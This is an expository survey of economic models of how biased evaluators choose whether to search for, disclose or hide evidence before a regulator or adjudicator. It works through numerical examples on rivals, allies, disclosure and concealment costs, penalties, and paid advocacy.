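A second evaluator's report works like the test, except that how informative it is depends on what he chooses to show. Under a disclosure cost, each evaluator shows less when the other shows more, so their choices are what economists call strategic substitutes. Under a concealment cost, each shows more when the other does, so the choices are strategic complements. Kartik and colleagues point out that even opposed evaluators cut back under a disclosure cost, although neither can rely on the other to argue his case, so the substitution is not simply free-riding.

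### A rival who leaves the regulator worse informed

A second evaluator brings evidence of his own, which may or may not make up for what the first one stops showing. Kartik and colleagues construct an example in which it doesn't. An informed evaluator's evidence is noisy 70% of the time, and noisy evidence is right 70% of the time. Otherwise it is conclusive. From a prior of 1/2, this gives four kinds of evidence:

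| Evidence | Belief it produces by itself | Probability if the drug works | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusive, unfavourable | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Noisy, unfavourable | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Noisy, favourable | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Conclusive, favourable | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |

The company is informed with probability 0.8, and showing evidence costs it 0.36. When it is the only evaluator, it shows both kinds of favourable evidence. It shows even a noisy favourable result because doing so gives it a payoff of 0.7 − 0.36 = 0.34, while hiding the result gives it 0.307, the regulator's belief when the company shows nothing. The regulator's expected loss is 0.1864.

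Add a rival who wants the drug to fail, with his own independent evidence and the same cost, and suppose the regulator expects both sides to behave as they would alone. A company with a noisy favourable result believes the drug has a 0.7 chance of working. If it hides the result, it sees three possibilities:

- The rival is silent, with probability 0.693. The two silences cancel out, and the regulator's belief is 0.5.
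- The rival shows noisy evidence, with probability 0.235, and her belief is 0.159.
- The rival shows conclusive evidence, with probability 0.072, and her belief is 0.

Hiding therefore gives the company 0.384 on average, compared with 0.34 for showing, so the company stops showing noisy evidence. It would not start again even if the rival hid his own noisy evidence, because hiding would still give it at least 0.3414. The rival reasons in the same way. In the only equilibrium, each side shows only conclusive evidence. The regulator learns the truth 24% of the time and otherwise keeps a belief of 1/2, so the expected loss is 0.19.

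If both sides had kept showing what each showed when alone, the regulator's loss would have fallen to 0.145. The rival's evidence therefore reduces her loss by 0.041, but the change in what the two sides show raises it by 0.045. A regulator who acts only when she is certain would still want the rival, because the company alone gives her certainty only 12% of the time.

The regulator is better off here with a like-minded ally than with the rival. Two companies that both want approval also stop showing noisy evidence, but their joint silence lowers the regulator's belief to 0.366 instead of leaving it at 1/2, and her loss is 0.183. An ally can also do harm, as Kartik and colleagues show with an example in which noisy evidence is right 80% of the time, evaluators are informed with probability 0.4, and the cost is 0.385. Adding the ally then raises the loss from 0.216 to 0.218.

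These effects are small and occur at high costs. In the example with the rival, the harm is certain only when the cost is between about 0.359 and 0.373. At any lower cost, there is an equilibrium in which at least one side still shows noisy evidence and the loss is at most 0.164. The example shows that an opponent can hurt, but gives no reason to expect that he usually will. Kartik and colleagues take it as a caution for arbitration and litigation, where disclosure costs are large but are left out of Shin's argument for adversarial procedures.

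Lowering the cost of disclosure can also increase the regulator's loss. If the cost in the example is 0.38 instead of 0.36, there is an equilibrium in which the rival never shows anything. Showing conclusive evidence against the drug would give him a payoff of 0.62, while staying silent gives him 0.627, because he expects the company's reports to achieve part of what he wants. The company then behaves as if it were alone, and the regulator's loss returns to 0.1864. A subsidy that cut the cost from 0.38 to 0.36 would lead the rival to disclose again and raise her loss to 0.19. But the equilibrium with a loss of 0.19 also exists at 0.38, so the higher cost helps her only if the parties settle on the equilibrium with the lower loss. If the cost is high enough, nobody shows anything and the loss is 0.25.

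Even free information can leave the regulator worse off. If a public database that exposes 24% of useless drugs replaces the rival in the original example, the company hides noisy evidence, as it did with the rival, and the regulator's loss again rises to 0.19. She would do better to promise in advance not to consult the database.

### Penalties for hiding evidence

When hiding evidence is costly, a second evaluator helps the regulator both by providing his own evidence and by inducing the first evaluator to show evidence that would otherwise stay hidden. The running example, in which trials are right 90% of the time and available with probability 0.8, shows how large the second benefit can be.

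Suppose the penalty for hiding is as bad for the company as a fall of 0.2 in the regulator's belief. The lone company then hides exactly half of its bad results. If it always hid them, the regulator's belief after silence would be 0.233. That is only 0.133 higher than the 0.1 the company gets by showing a bad result, so the gain from hiding would be smaller than the penalty. If it never hid them, silence would mean only that it had no trial, and hiding would gain it 0.4, more than the penalty. When it hides half, the belief after silence is 0.3, and the gain equals the penalty.

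Suppose there is also a rival who faces the same penalty, and the regulator expects both to show everything. A company that hides a bad result leaves her belief at 1/2 for the moment. But the company now thinks the drug has only a 10% chance of working, so it expects the rival's trial to go badly too and lower her belief, to 0.295 on average. Hiding gains the company 0.195, just less than the penalty, so it shows the result, and both sides end up showing everything.

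| Regulator's sources | Expected loss with no penalty | Expected loss with a penalty of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Company alone | 0.143 | 0.138 |
| Company and opposed rival | 0.100 | 0.074 |
| Company and like-minded ally | 0.093 | 0.074 |

The penalty has little effect by itself but a much larger one when combined with a second evaluator. The regulator would need a penalty of 0.4 to make the lone company show everything. An ally also no longer has an advantage over a rival, because evaluators who hide nothing are equally informative whatever they want. Kartik and colleagues conclude that extra sources are safest where the law already punishes suppression, as with prosecutors who must hand over evidence that helps the defence, or financial advisers who owe duties to their clients.

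A cost of exaggerating works like a cost of hiding. In another model by Kartik and colleagues, an evaluator can inflate his report, but at a cost that rises the further he departs from the truth. The better the outside information, the more he expects it to correct any belief he inflates, so the less he gains from inflating it. If several evaluators report at once, some inflating and others deflating, each treats the others' reports as outside information. Adding an evaluator then makes the rest more honest, and raising one evaluator's cost of lying makes all of them reveal more.

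### Other arrangements

The same pattern holds with any number of evaluators whose evidence is conditionally independent. Kartik and colleagues find that more evaluators always help if hiding is costly, and may help or hurt if showing is costly. A second evaluator with more accurate evidence affects the first in the same way as one who is more likely to have evidence, although this result requires a further technical condition if showing is costly.

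Evaluators may also report in turn. The second adjusts his report to what the first has said, as he does without costs, but the first now anticipates the second's report. If showing evidence is costly and the first knows that a well-informed colleague will follow, he hides more than he would alone. If hiding is costly, he shows more than he would alone, and the decision maker is always better off than if she heard only him. Whether she does better to hear them in turn or together depends on the case.

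The regulator may not know which way an evaluator leans. Suppose, in the graded example, that the evaluator is equally likely to want the drug approved or rejected. His silence then gives the regulator no information about the drug, and the silence belief is 1/2. With a disclosure cost of 0.1, an evaluator who favours the drug shows evidence only above 0.6 and one who opposes it shows evidence only below 0.4, so neither shows anything in between. An evaluator known to favour the drug would show everything above 0.418, so he shows more when the regulator knows his bias. With a disclosure cost, adding a second evaluator still makes both types hide more, because each expects the further information to correct the regulator in his favour after silence.

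The theorem also covers an evaluator who pays for a test without knowing the result. When a company takes a public test, the regulator infers that it is fairly confident and groups it with more confident companies. The least confident company in that group expects the test to lower her opinion of it, and a more accurate test would lower it further. Kartik and colleagues therefore find that fewer companies volunteer for more accurate tests. A monopoly testing firm would earn the most by selling a test that reveals nothing. If companies' private beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the firm can charge 0.5 for this test, and every company will pay because the regulator would assume the worst about any that refused. With a perfectly accurate test, the best price is 0.25, only half of the companies buy, and the firm earns a quarter as much.

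### Preferences and shared evidence

The theorem predicts average beliefs, so the argument works only if evaluators care just about the average. That is true of a company that gains equally from each increase in the regulator's belief, but not of one that needs her belief to pass a threshold for approval.

Kartik and colleagues show that without costs, the results require only that an evaluator always prefers a higher belief or always a lower one, but that with costs this is not enough. Suppose the company's payoff is −1/*P*, where *P* is the regulator's belief, so the payoff falls steeply as the belief nears zero. The company has a bad result that puts its own belief at 0.1, and the silence belief is 0.3. Hiding the result raises its payoff from −10 to −3.3, a gain of 6.7. If the regulator will also see a test that is right 90% of the time, her belief may fall almost to zero. Hiding protects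 the company against this, so the gain from hiding rises to about 49. For such a company, more outside information makes hiding more attractive even when hiding is costly, the reverse of the main result. The main results still hold for payoffs that rise with the square root of the belief, as long as any concealment cost is small.

The argument also requires the evaluators' evidence to be independent. If an evaluator hides a result that his rival may also hold, he knows something about what the rival is likely to report that the decision maker doesn't. The two then disagree about how the new evidence arises as well as about the drug. The theorem assumes that they agree on how it arises, so it no longer applies, and Kartik and colleagues consider a general analysis intractable.

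Emons and Fluet (2019), in *Strategic communication with reporting costs*, study the opposite extreme, where both parties know the right award exactly. An adjudicator must set an award between 0 and 1 and wants it as close as possible to the right amount. The defendant wants a low award and the plaintiff a high one, and each can prove the right amount at a cost. If neither does, the adjudicator makes a default award. The defendant offers proof only if the right amount is below the default by more than his cost, and the plaintiff only if it is above the default by more than hers. The adjudicator therefore never learns the right amount when it is close to the default.

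If all amounts are equally likely and proof costs each party 0.1, the hidden band is 0.2 wide. If the adjudicator refuses to hear the plaintiff, the default rises to 0.9 and the hidden band runs from 0.8 to 1, which is also 0.2 wide. Her expected loss is 0.00067 in both cases, so hearing the plaintiff as well as the defendant does not reduce it.

If middling amounts are more likely, the place of the band matters. Emons and Fluet calculate the losses for several bell-shaped distributions. For one centred on 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.11, they are:

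| Cost of proof to each party | Expected loss with both parties | Expected loss with the defendant only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.00190 | 0.00296 |
| 0.05 | 0.00028 | 0.00020 |
| 0.02 | 0.000019 | 0.0000003 |

At a cost of 0.05, amounts between 0.45 and 0.55 stay hidden when both parties are heard, and about a third of all cases fall in that range. With the plaintiff excluded, the default is 0.68 and the defendant proves everything below 0.63, so amounts above 0.63 stay hidden. This range is much wider but contains only about 12% of cases. At a cost of 0.10, the errors within the wider range are large enough to outweigh the advantage of hiding fewer cases.

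The adjudicator could do better still by announcing that she will give the maximum award after silence. The defendant would then prove every amount below 0.95, so almost nothing would stay hidden. But the adjudicator would have to keep her word, and after silence she would want to reduce the award because she would know that the right amount was probably a little below 1. A defendant who expected the reduction would stay silent more often, and the default would fall back to 0.68. Excluding the plaintiff is a cruder way to put the burden of proof on the defendant, but it works even if the adjudicator cannot commit to an award. When proof is free, neither method helps her.

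Emons and Fluet also let the plaintiff be uninformed some of the time. In their example, all amounts are equally likely, the defendant always knows the right amount and pays 0.2 to prove it, and the plaintiff can prove it for free when she knows it. As her chance of knowing rises from zero to about 94%, the adjudicator's loss rises from 0.005 to 0.013. When a plaintiff who is probably informed stays silent, the adjudicator infers that the amount is probably low and lowers the default. The defendant then has less to gain from proving that the amount is low, so he stops. The adjudicator does better to exclude the plaintiff unless she knows the right amount at least about 98% of the time.

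## Models in which evaluators must pay to find evidence

In most of the models so far, each evaluator has evidence with a fixed probability, but finding evidence usually takes work. A drug company chooses which trials to fund, and a prosecutor decides how long to spend on each case. In *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) let each evaluator choose how hard to search and then what to show. They find that each one searches less when another is searching, whether the two want the same verdict or opposite ones. A decision maker may therefore do better with one biased evaluator than with two, even if the second would argue the other side.

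Kartik and colleagues point out that intuition does not settle whether a rival makes a company search harder for evidence. The company might search more, because it needs more evidence to counter the rival's, or less, because the regulator responds less to any one source.

### Why a biased evaluator searches

Suppose the drug company chooses *x*, the probability that it finds evidence, and pays more for a higher *x*. The regulator cannot see how hard the company searched and cannot offer rewards tied to her decision.

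If the company had to publish whatever it found, it would not search. A trial would leave the regulator's belief at 0.5 on average, so a company that cares only about that average would gain nothing by paying for one.

The company does have a reason to search if it can hide bad results, because a good result lets it avoid the suspicion that falls on silence. Suppose hiding is free and the regulator expects the company to have evidence with probability 0.8, so her belief after silence is 0.233. A good result raises her belief to 0.9. If the company finds nothing, or hides a bad result, her belief is 0.233. A good result therefore gains the company 0.667, and evidence is good half the time, so having evidence is worth 0.333 before the company knows how the trial will turn out.

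Overall, the company gains nothing from this. The regulator's belief still averages 0.5, and the company has paid for the search. It would be better off if it could prove that it had never searched. But if the regulator believed this without proof, she would not take silence as a sign of hidden evidence, and the company could gain by searching in secret.

### How a second evaluator weakens the motive

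Adding a rival who has his own trial with probability 0.8 and hides results that favour the drug lowers the value of having evidence from 0.333 to 0.234. A company with a good result thinks the drug has a 0.9 chance of working. If it shows the result, the regulator agrees, and the company expects her belief to stay at 0.9 on average after the rival's report. If the company had not found the result, her belief would start at 0.233, which the company would consider too low, and the rival's report would tend to raise it, to an average of 0.433. The good result therefore gains the company 0.467 instead of 0.667.

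Kartik and colleagues base their general proof on this correction, using the theorem that better information moves another person's belief, on average, towards one's own. The rival makes silence less damaging to the company, so the company has less reason to avoid it. He can do this without changing what the company shows.

An ally who also wants the drug approved weakens the motive further. If the drug works, the ally will probably have a good result to show too. In cases where the company would have found a good result, it can then expect the regulator's belief to reach 0.510 even if it has found nothing, so the value of having evidence falls to 0.195.

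To see what this does to the regulator, suppose hiding is still free and a search level of *x* costs 0.18*x*², in units of her belief:

| Regulator's sources | Search by each evaluator | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Company alone | 1 | 0.090 |
| Company and opposed rival | 0.63 | 0.137 |
| Company and like-minded ally | 0.56 | 0.141 |

The lone company searches until it is certain to have evidence, so unraveling is complete. When there are two companies, each stops searching well short of certainty, so silence can again plausibly mean that a company found nothing.

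### A lone evaluator who risks a penalty for hiding

The 2012 version of the model, by Xu and Suen, adds a penalty θ for hiding evidence. It represents the chance that an auditor, a whistleblower or a journalist will find out, and the punishment or damaged reputation that would follow. They write the company's payoff as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}x\,U_{\text{good}}+\tfrac{1}{2}x\,U_{\text{bad}}+(1-x)\,U_{\text{none}}-C(x)$$

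where *C*(*x*) is the cost of searching and each *U* is the belief the company expects the regulator to reach, less any penalty. A little more search therefore gains the company

$$\text{value of evidence}=\tfrac{1}{2}U_{\text{good}}+\tfrac{1}{2}U_{\text{bad}}-U_{\text{none}}$$

for each unit of *x*. A good result gives it γ, the accuracy of the evidence. No result gives it the silence belief *s*. A bad result gives it 1 − γ if shown and *s* − θ if hidden.

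If the company hides every bad result, *s* is (1 − γ*x*)/(2 − *x*). If it shows some or all of them, the regulator's reading of silence must leave it indifferent between showing and hiding, so *s* is 1 − γ + θ. Substituting these gives

$$\text{value of evidence}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{2\gamma-1}{2(2-x)}-\dfrac{\theta}{2} & \text{if it hides every bad result}\\[2ex] \gamma-\tfrac{1}{2}-\theta & \text{if it shows some or all of them}\end{cases}$$

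In the second case, the value is exactly ½ − *s*, the amount by which silence lowers the regulator's belief.

With an accuracy of 0.9, a penalty of 0.1 and a search cost of 0.125*x*², the marginal cost of search is 0.25*x*, which never exceeds 0.25. If the regulator expects almost no search, evidence is worth 0.15 to the company. This value rises as she expects more search, because she then draws a more unfavourable conclusion from silence. It reaches 0.30 at an expected search level of 0.857 and stays there. The value exceeds the marginal cost at every expected level of search, so the company always gains by searching a little more than she expects, and the only equilibrium is full search. The company then shows every result, and the regulator's expected loss is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

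The regulator never observes silence in this equilibrium, so Bayes' rule does not determine what she would believe if she did. Xu and Suen set this belief at 0.2, its value when search is just short of certain to find evidence. For example, if the company could reach at most a 99% chance of finding evidence, it would hide about 6% of its bad results, silence would lower her belief to 0.2, and her loss would be 0.093. Any lower belief after silence would also support the equilibrium. But if her belief stayed at 0.5 after an unexpected silence, the company would hide its bad results and search less.

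The lone company is much less useful to a naive regulator, whose belief always stays at 0.5 after silence. Evidence is worth only 0.15 to the company, so it searches at 0.6. It hides every bad result, and her expected loss is 0.202. Adding a rival lowers this loss to 0.144. She has no suspicion of silence for the rival to weaken, and the company searches just as hard as before. The case for a single evaluator therefore applies only to a regulator who is suspicious of silence.

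### Two opposed evaluators who both search less

If a rival faces the same costs and both sides hide every bad result, the value of evidence to each is

$$\frac{2\gamma-1}{4\,[1-2\gamma(1-\gamma)x]}-\frac{\theta}{2}$$

With the numbers above, this is 0.2/(1 − 0.18*x*) − 0.05. It equals the marginal cost of 0.25*x* when *x* is about 0.72, where both are about 0.18. If the regulator expected a lone company to search that hard, the company would value evidence at 0.262, so it would search more.

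At this level of search, silence by itself would lower the regulator's belief to 0.276. A company that has found nothing expects the rival's report to raise this to 0.335, which makes finding nothing less of a problem. A company that is hiding a bad result expects the rival's report to lower it to 0.229. Showing the bad result would give the company 0.1, while hiding it gives 0.129 after the penalty, so the company does hide it. The rival reasons in the same way, and the regulator faces these outcomes:

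| Company | Rival | Probability | Belief that the drug works | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a good result | Silent | 0.313 | 0.959 | 0.012 |
| Silent | Shows a bad result | 0.313 | 0.041 | 0.012 |
| Shows a good result | Shows a bad result | 0.047 | 0.5 | 0.012 |
| Silent | Silent | 0.328 | 0.5 | 0.082 |

Her expected loss is about 0.118, compared with 0.09 when only the company searches. The two sides together spend slightly more on search than the company did alone (0.129 against 0.125), but she sees no evidence in a third of cases.

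The pair does worse than the company alone because less search also makes hiding worthwhile. If both sides searched fully and showed everything, her loss would be 0.055. If they searched at 0.72 but still showed everything, it would be 0.084, which is lower than with the company alone. The drop in search therefore adds 0.029 to her loss, and the hiding adds another 0.033.

Xu and Suen contrast their result with Shin's finding that two advocates do better than one neutral investigator. Shin's model fixes how well informed each party is. When the parties instead choose how hard to search, two biased evaluators can do worse than one biased evaluator, and therefore worse than one unbiased evaluator with the same evidence.

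The comparison assumes, as Xu and Suen do, that both sides search equally hard. The same numbers also allow a lopsided equilibrium in which the company searches fully and shows everything, while the rival searches at only about 0.10. The regulator's loss is then 0.088, slightly lower than without the rival. Such outcomes are plausible when each side searches less because the other searches more, so the harm from adding an opponent depends partly on which equilibrium the two sides reach.

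### Cheap search, expensive search

Keeping the accuracy at 0.9 and the penalty at 0.1, the comparison changes with the cost of search:

| Cost of full search | Search by lone company | Its share of bad results hidden | Loss | Search by each of two opponents | Their share of unfavourable results hidden | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 1 | None | 0.090 | 1 | None | 0.055 |
| 0.08 | 1 | None | 0.090 | 0.85 | 48% | 0.082 |
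| 0.125 | 1 | None | 0.090 | 0.72 | All | 0.118 |
| 0.175 | 0.86 | All | 0.130 | 0.48 | All | 0.165 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | All | 0.210 | 0.32 | All | 0.195 |

The lone company is better than two opponents when full search costs between about 0.094 and 0.19. When search is very cheap, both opponents search fully, so the regulator gets two trials instead of one. When search is very expensive, no evaluator finds much, and the evidence added by a second evaluator outweighs the small drop in how much each one searches.

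A single evaluator's advantage grows as the evidence becomes more accurate. When one trial is nearly perfect, a second adds little information but still reduces the motive to search. If trials are right 99% of the time and full search costs 0.125, the regulator's loss is 0.010 with the company alone and 0.056 with the opposed pair. Xu and Suen prove that one evaluator is better whenever the evidence is accurate enough and the marginal cost at full search is less than ½ − θ.

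In these examples, the pair hides a larger share of its unfavourable results than the lone evaluator because it searches less, which makes silence more believable. For a given amount of search, however, each member of a pair hides less than a lone evaluator would, for the reasons given in the discussion of concealment costs. If the marginal cost of search rose almost vertically at some point, the pair would search nearly as hard as the lone evaluator and could hide a smaller share.

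### Why penalties for hiding can backfire

In the models with fixed evidence, a penalty for hiding made evaluators show more. Here it also makes search less attractive, since being able to hide a bad result is part of what makes looking worthwhile. With a full search cost of 0.125, the two effects combine as follows:

| Penalty for hiding | Search by lone company | Its share of bad results hidden | Loss | Search by each of two opponents | Loss |
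|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 1 | None | 0.090 | 0.97 | 0.062 |
| 0.1 | 1 | None | 0.090 | 0.72 | 0.118 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | Half | 0.138 | 0.47 | 0.167 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | All | 0.210 | 0.24 | 0.211 |
| 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |

Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.3 makes the lone company switch from hiding no bad results to hiding all of them. The company searches less, so the regulator has less reason to suspect it of hiding something when it reports nothing, and the gain from hiding grows faster than the penalty. Xu and Suen prove that a higher penalty always reduces search. If the cost of search rises with the square of the amount of search, a higher penalty also makes the lone evaluator hide a larger share of bad results, or leaves the share at 100%. In that case, it also makes the decision maker worse off whenever search falls. With other cost functions, a higher penalty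 may reduce the share hidden.

With a penalty of 0.2, the lone company chooses a 0.8 chance of having evidence, the same chance that the earlier penalty example took as fixed. In that example, adding a rival cut the loss to 0.074. Here, when a rival is added, each side lowers its chance of having evidence to 0.47 and hides every unfavourable result, and the loss rises to 0.167. A penalty of 0.4, which was enough for full disclosure in the earlier example, now stops the company from running trials.

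Xu and Suen cite a 2009 model by Dahm, González and Porteiro in which forcing drug companies to disclose trial results deters them from running the trials. Herresthal's *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* reaches a related result for an adviser who can run one test after another. The decision maker is at least as well off when the adviser tests in private and chooses what to show as when every result is public, provided that they weigh the two possible errors differently enough.

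The penalty is harmful in these models because the company can choose not to look for evidence. A regulator who wants more disclosure may therefore have to ensure that the company looks, for example by requiring a trial before she will consider a drug.

### Allies search less than rivals

When the evidence was fixed and evaluators could hide it freely, adding a like-minded evaluator was slightly better for the regulator than adding an opposed one. That ranking can reverse when evaluators must pay to search. With a penalty of 0.1 and a full search cost of 0.125, two like-minded evaluators each search at about 0.60 and the regulator's loss is 0.133, while an opposed pair searches at 0.72 and the loss is 0.118.

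Xu and Suen explain the difference by imagining that the regulator hears the other evaluator first. After a rival's report, her belief tends to be unfavourable to the company, so the company can still raise it a lot. After an ally's report, her belief is already fairly favourable, so the company can raise it less. The company then has less reason to hide a bad result, but also less reason to look for a good one. They prove that like-minded evaluators search less than opposed ones unless both pairs search fully, but that either pair may hide the larger share of its evidence.

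Whether an ally or a rival is better depends on how much their search levels differ. When full search costs 0.25, the rival searches at a level of 0.32 and the ally at 0.31. Because these levels are so close, the ally is again better, with a loss of 0.193 compared with 0.195 for the rival.

### Payoffs that are not linear

All these results assume that the company gains the same amount from each equal increase in the regulator's belief, and Kartik and colleagues describe this linearity as a key assumption. The running example shows what happens without it. In the table below, hiding evidence is free, the regulator expects both sides to have evidence with probability 0.8, and *P* is her belief that the drug works. The units differ between rows, so values can be compared only within a row.

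| Company's payoff | Value of evidence to the company alone | Value of evidence when there is a rival |
|---|---|---|
| *P* | 0.333 | 0.234 |
| Square root of *P* | 0.233 | 0.156 |
| −1/*P* | 1.59 | 2.47 |
| 1 if *P* is at least 0.8, otherwise 0 | 0.500 | 0.428 |
| 1 if *P* is at least 0.95, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.428 |

The conclusion holds with the square root but reverses with −1/*P*, as it did with concealment costs. If the company is silent and the rival shows a bad result, the regulator's belief falls to 0.033, so the company values a good result partly as insurance against the rival.

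Whether a rival helps depends on the approval threshold. If the regulator approves the drug at a belief of 0.8, a good result is enough, and a rival can only hinder. If she requires 0.95, the company's single trial can never persuade her, so a lone company does not run it. With a well-informed rival, a good result followed by the rival's silence raises her belief to 0.967, which gives the company a reason to run the trial. Since many real decisions are a yes or a no, this seriously limits the case for a single evaluator, at least where one source cannot meet the standard of proof.

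Linearity matters less when evidence is conclusive. Wong and Yang (2018), in *Dynamic Expert Incentives*, mention a model by Yang in which opposed experts with conclusive evidence still search less because of each other. Their payoffs need not be linear in the decision maker's belief, as long as each expert's payoff always rises or always falls with it. Conclusive evidence removes the risk in the −1/*P* example. If the company could have proved that the drug works, the rival cannot have proof that it doesn't, so his silence can only raise the regulator's belief. This makes it safer for the company to have found nothing.

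### Advisers who care about the decision

The company doesn't care whether the drug works, but many advisers want the right decision and disagree about what it is likely to be. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) study a single adviser who has the same goals as the decision maker but a different opinion. Both want to minimize the squared difference between the decision maker's action and an unknown number. She expects the number to be 0 on average, and the adviser expects it to be μ. He can search for a noisy signal of the number and then show or hide what he finds.

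Che and Kartik find that an adviser whose opinion differs from the decision maker's searches harder for evidence but shows less of what he finds. If his opinion is higher than hers, he hides moderately low signals because they would lower her action more than he wants. He shows very low signals because they convince even him that her action should fall. A biased company would hide both kinds.

He has three reasons to search. A signal reduces uncertainty, which he values because he wants the decision to be right. He also expects it to move her towards his opinion. Finally, showing a signal spares him the suspicion she attaches to silence. To measure the first two, suppose that everyone will see the signal, so he cannot hide it. Let σ² be the variance of the unknown number, and let ρ be the weight that a Bayesian gives to the signal rather than to her prior opinion. The gain from finding the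 signal is then

$$\rho\sigma^2+(2\rho-\rho^2)\mu^2$$

With σ² = 1 and ρ = ½, an adviser who shares the decision maker's opinion gains 0.5 from the signal. An adviser whose opinion differs by 1 gains 1.25, so his incentive to search is two and a half times as large. If he can hide the signal, wanting to avoid suspicion gives him another reason to search.

Che and Kartik prove that some difference of opinion between a decision maker and her adviser is always better for her than none. When the difference is small, the adviser hides almost nothing, but his wish to persuade her makes him search noticeably harder for evidence.

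A difference in what the adviser wants is less useful than a difference of opinion. If he shares her opinion but wants her action to be higher by *b* whatever the truth is, he does not expect a signal to move her his way, so when the signal is public he gains the same 0.5 as an unbiased adviser. When it is private, he searches harder to avoid suspicion, but he also hides more. In one numerical example, a small *b* makes the decision maker worse off than with an unbiased adviser, and she is better off only when *b* is above about 1.4.

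The two differences interact through an extra term, 2ρ*b*μ. A zealot with *b* = 1 and μ = 1, who wants a high action and expects the evidence to support it, gains 2.25 from finding a public signal. A sceptic with *b* = 1 and μ = −1, who also wants a high action but expects the evidence to go against him, gains only 0.25. The decision maker can remove the motive to hide evidence by choosing an adviser whose two differences cancel out once the signal is known. With μ = 1 and *b* = −0.5, the adviser agrees with her about what to do after any signal, so he shows everything he finds, and he still gains 0.75 from finding a signal.

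The adviser has these incentives only if he has somebody to persuade. In a version where the adviser and the decision maker can both search and all findings are public, Che and Kartik find that an adviser with a different opinion searches less if the decision maker hands him the decision, because he can then act on his own opinion without evidence.

#### Two advisers consulted in turn

In *Costly Expertise*, Gerardi and Yariv (2007) ask which experts to hire, and in what order, when the experts care about the decision and nobody can hide a result. A manager must continue or abort a project that is equally likely to be great or inferior. She thinks it worse to continue an inferior project than to abort a great one, so without advice she aborts. Each expert chooses how accurate his report will be and pays more for greater accuracy.

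For a broad class of cost functions, a manager whose own bias is not too strong does best to hire two experts with the same extreme bias, opposite to hers. Both care only about the mistake of aborting a great project. She consults one expert first and aborts the project if his report is bad. If it is good, she consults the other and follows the second report.

For example, let the marginal cost of accuracy *p* be (*p* − ½)/[2(1 − *p*)], and suppose she gives a weight of 0.6 to continuing an inferior project and 0.4 to aborting a great one. Her best options of each kind are:

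| Arrangement | Accuracy of each report | Expected cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| No expert | – | 0.200 |
| One expert | 75% | 0.125 |
| Two experts at the same time | 71% | 0.126 |
| Two experts in turn | 72%, then 80% | 0.102 |

Two experts who work at the same time are slightly worse than one, because each knows that the other's report may make his own irrelevant. When experts are consulted in sequence, the second works hardest, because the decision maker consults him only when his report will decide the matter. Experts who fear losing a great project have the strongest reason to be accurate, because a single mistaken report is enough to stop it.

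This result supports adding a second biased expert, but one who shares the first expert's bias and whom the manager consults only after a good report. It does not carry over directly to evidence that experts can hide, because if the first expert could hide a bad report, the manager would have to decide what to do when that expert reports nothing.

### Search over time

Wong and Yang let the search continue indefinitely, which can make two evaluators encourage each other. Both evaluators have the same bias and benefit at every moment from the decision maker's belief being high. Each can search for conclusive evidence, and in the main version each learns at once what the other has found. They show good news immediately and hide bad news forever. The longer the decision maker hears nothing, the lower her belief falls.

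If the experts have equal search costs, each searches no harder than he would alone. In one example, the decision maker's belief starts at 0.5, an expert at full effort finds evidence at a rate of one discovery per unit of time, the discount rate is 1, and full effort costs 0.2055 per unit of time. A single expert works at full effort from the start, but two experts each begin at about 22% of full effort, so together they initially do less than half as much as one would alone. They work harder as the decision maker's belief falls and eventually reach full effort.

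If the experts' search costs differ, the low-cost expert can motivate the high-cost one to search. Suppose the decision maker starts with a belief of 0.9, and the experts' costs are 0.08 and 0.15. The high-cost expert would never search if he were the only expert, because her belief would stay at 0.9 and proof of good news would raise it only a little. The low-cost expert always searches. If only he searched and she heard nothing, her belief would fall to 0.77 after one unit of time and to 0.55 after two. Proof of good news would then raise her belief by much more, so the high-cost expert would start to look for it. Wong and Yang show that this can happen even if each expert keeps bad news from the other, although an expert who has heard nothing from his colleague then becomes more pessimistic.

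This encouragement depends on suspicion building up over time, so it cannot arise when the evaluators search and report only once. It can also lead to no search at all. Suppose the lower-cost evaluator is only just willing to search alone. If his colleague's cost is too high for the colleague ever to join in, there is an equilibrium in which the lower-cost evaluator searches at full effort. If the colleague's cost is low enough that he would join in later, the lower-cost evaluator prefers to leave the work to him. But the colleague will not start unless the decision maker's belief has already fallen, so neither of them searches.

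## Models in which a sponsor pays, selects or filters the evaluator

The evaluators in the previous section search for evidence because they care about the verdict, and the decision maker cannot change how much they care. But often somebody pays the evaluator and sets the terms. A decision maker who pays can write a contract that makes a neutral investigator act as an advocate, while an interested party who pays can choose which results the decision maker sees.

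### Paying for advocacy

The best-known argument for hiring opposed evaluators is in *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999). *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the model in a simple form. Suppose a government can expand a programme, cut it or leave it alone. There may be a good reason to expand it, a good reason to cut it, both or neither. Looking for either reason costs an investigator *K* and turns up hard evidence with probability *x*. The government expands the programme if it sees only evidence for expansion, cuts it if it sees only evidence for cuts, and leaves it alone if it sees both or neither.

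The government can see the evidence, but neither the evidence nor the investigator's effort can be verified to enforce a contract, so the government can tie his pay only to the decision.

Suppose it asks one investigator to look for both reasons and pays him *w* if the programme changes. If he looks for only one reason, he earns *w* with probability *x*. If he looks for both, he earns it with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*), because two findings cancel out and leave the programme as it was. The second search therefore adds only *x*(1 − 2*x*) to his chance of being paid. Now suppose the government hires two advocates and pays one only if it expands the programme and the other only if it cuts it. Each wins if he finds evidence and the other doesn't, which has probability *x*(1 − *x*). The payments needed are

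$$\text{one investigator: } w=\frac{K}{x(1-2x)} \qquad \text{each advocate: } w=\frac{K}{x(1-x)}$$

On average, the two advocates together cost the government 2*K*, the same as their searches cost them. The single investigator costs 3.5*K* if *x* is 0.3 and 6*K* if *x* is 0.4. If *x* is 0.5 or more, no payment will make him do both searches, because the second is at least as likely to lose him his reward as to earn it. Paying him when the programme stays the same doesn't help, since he could then earn the money by doing nothing.

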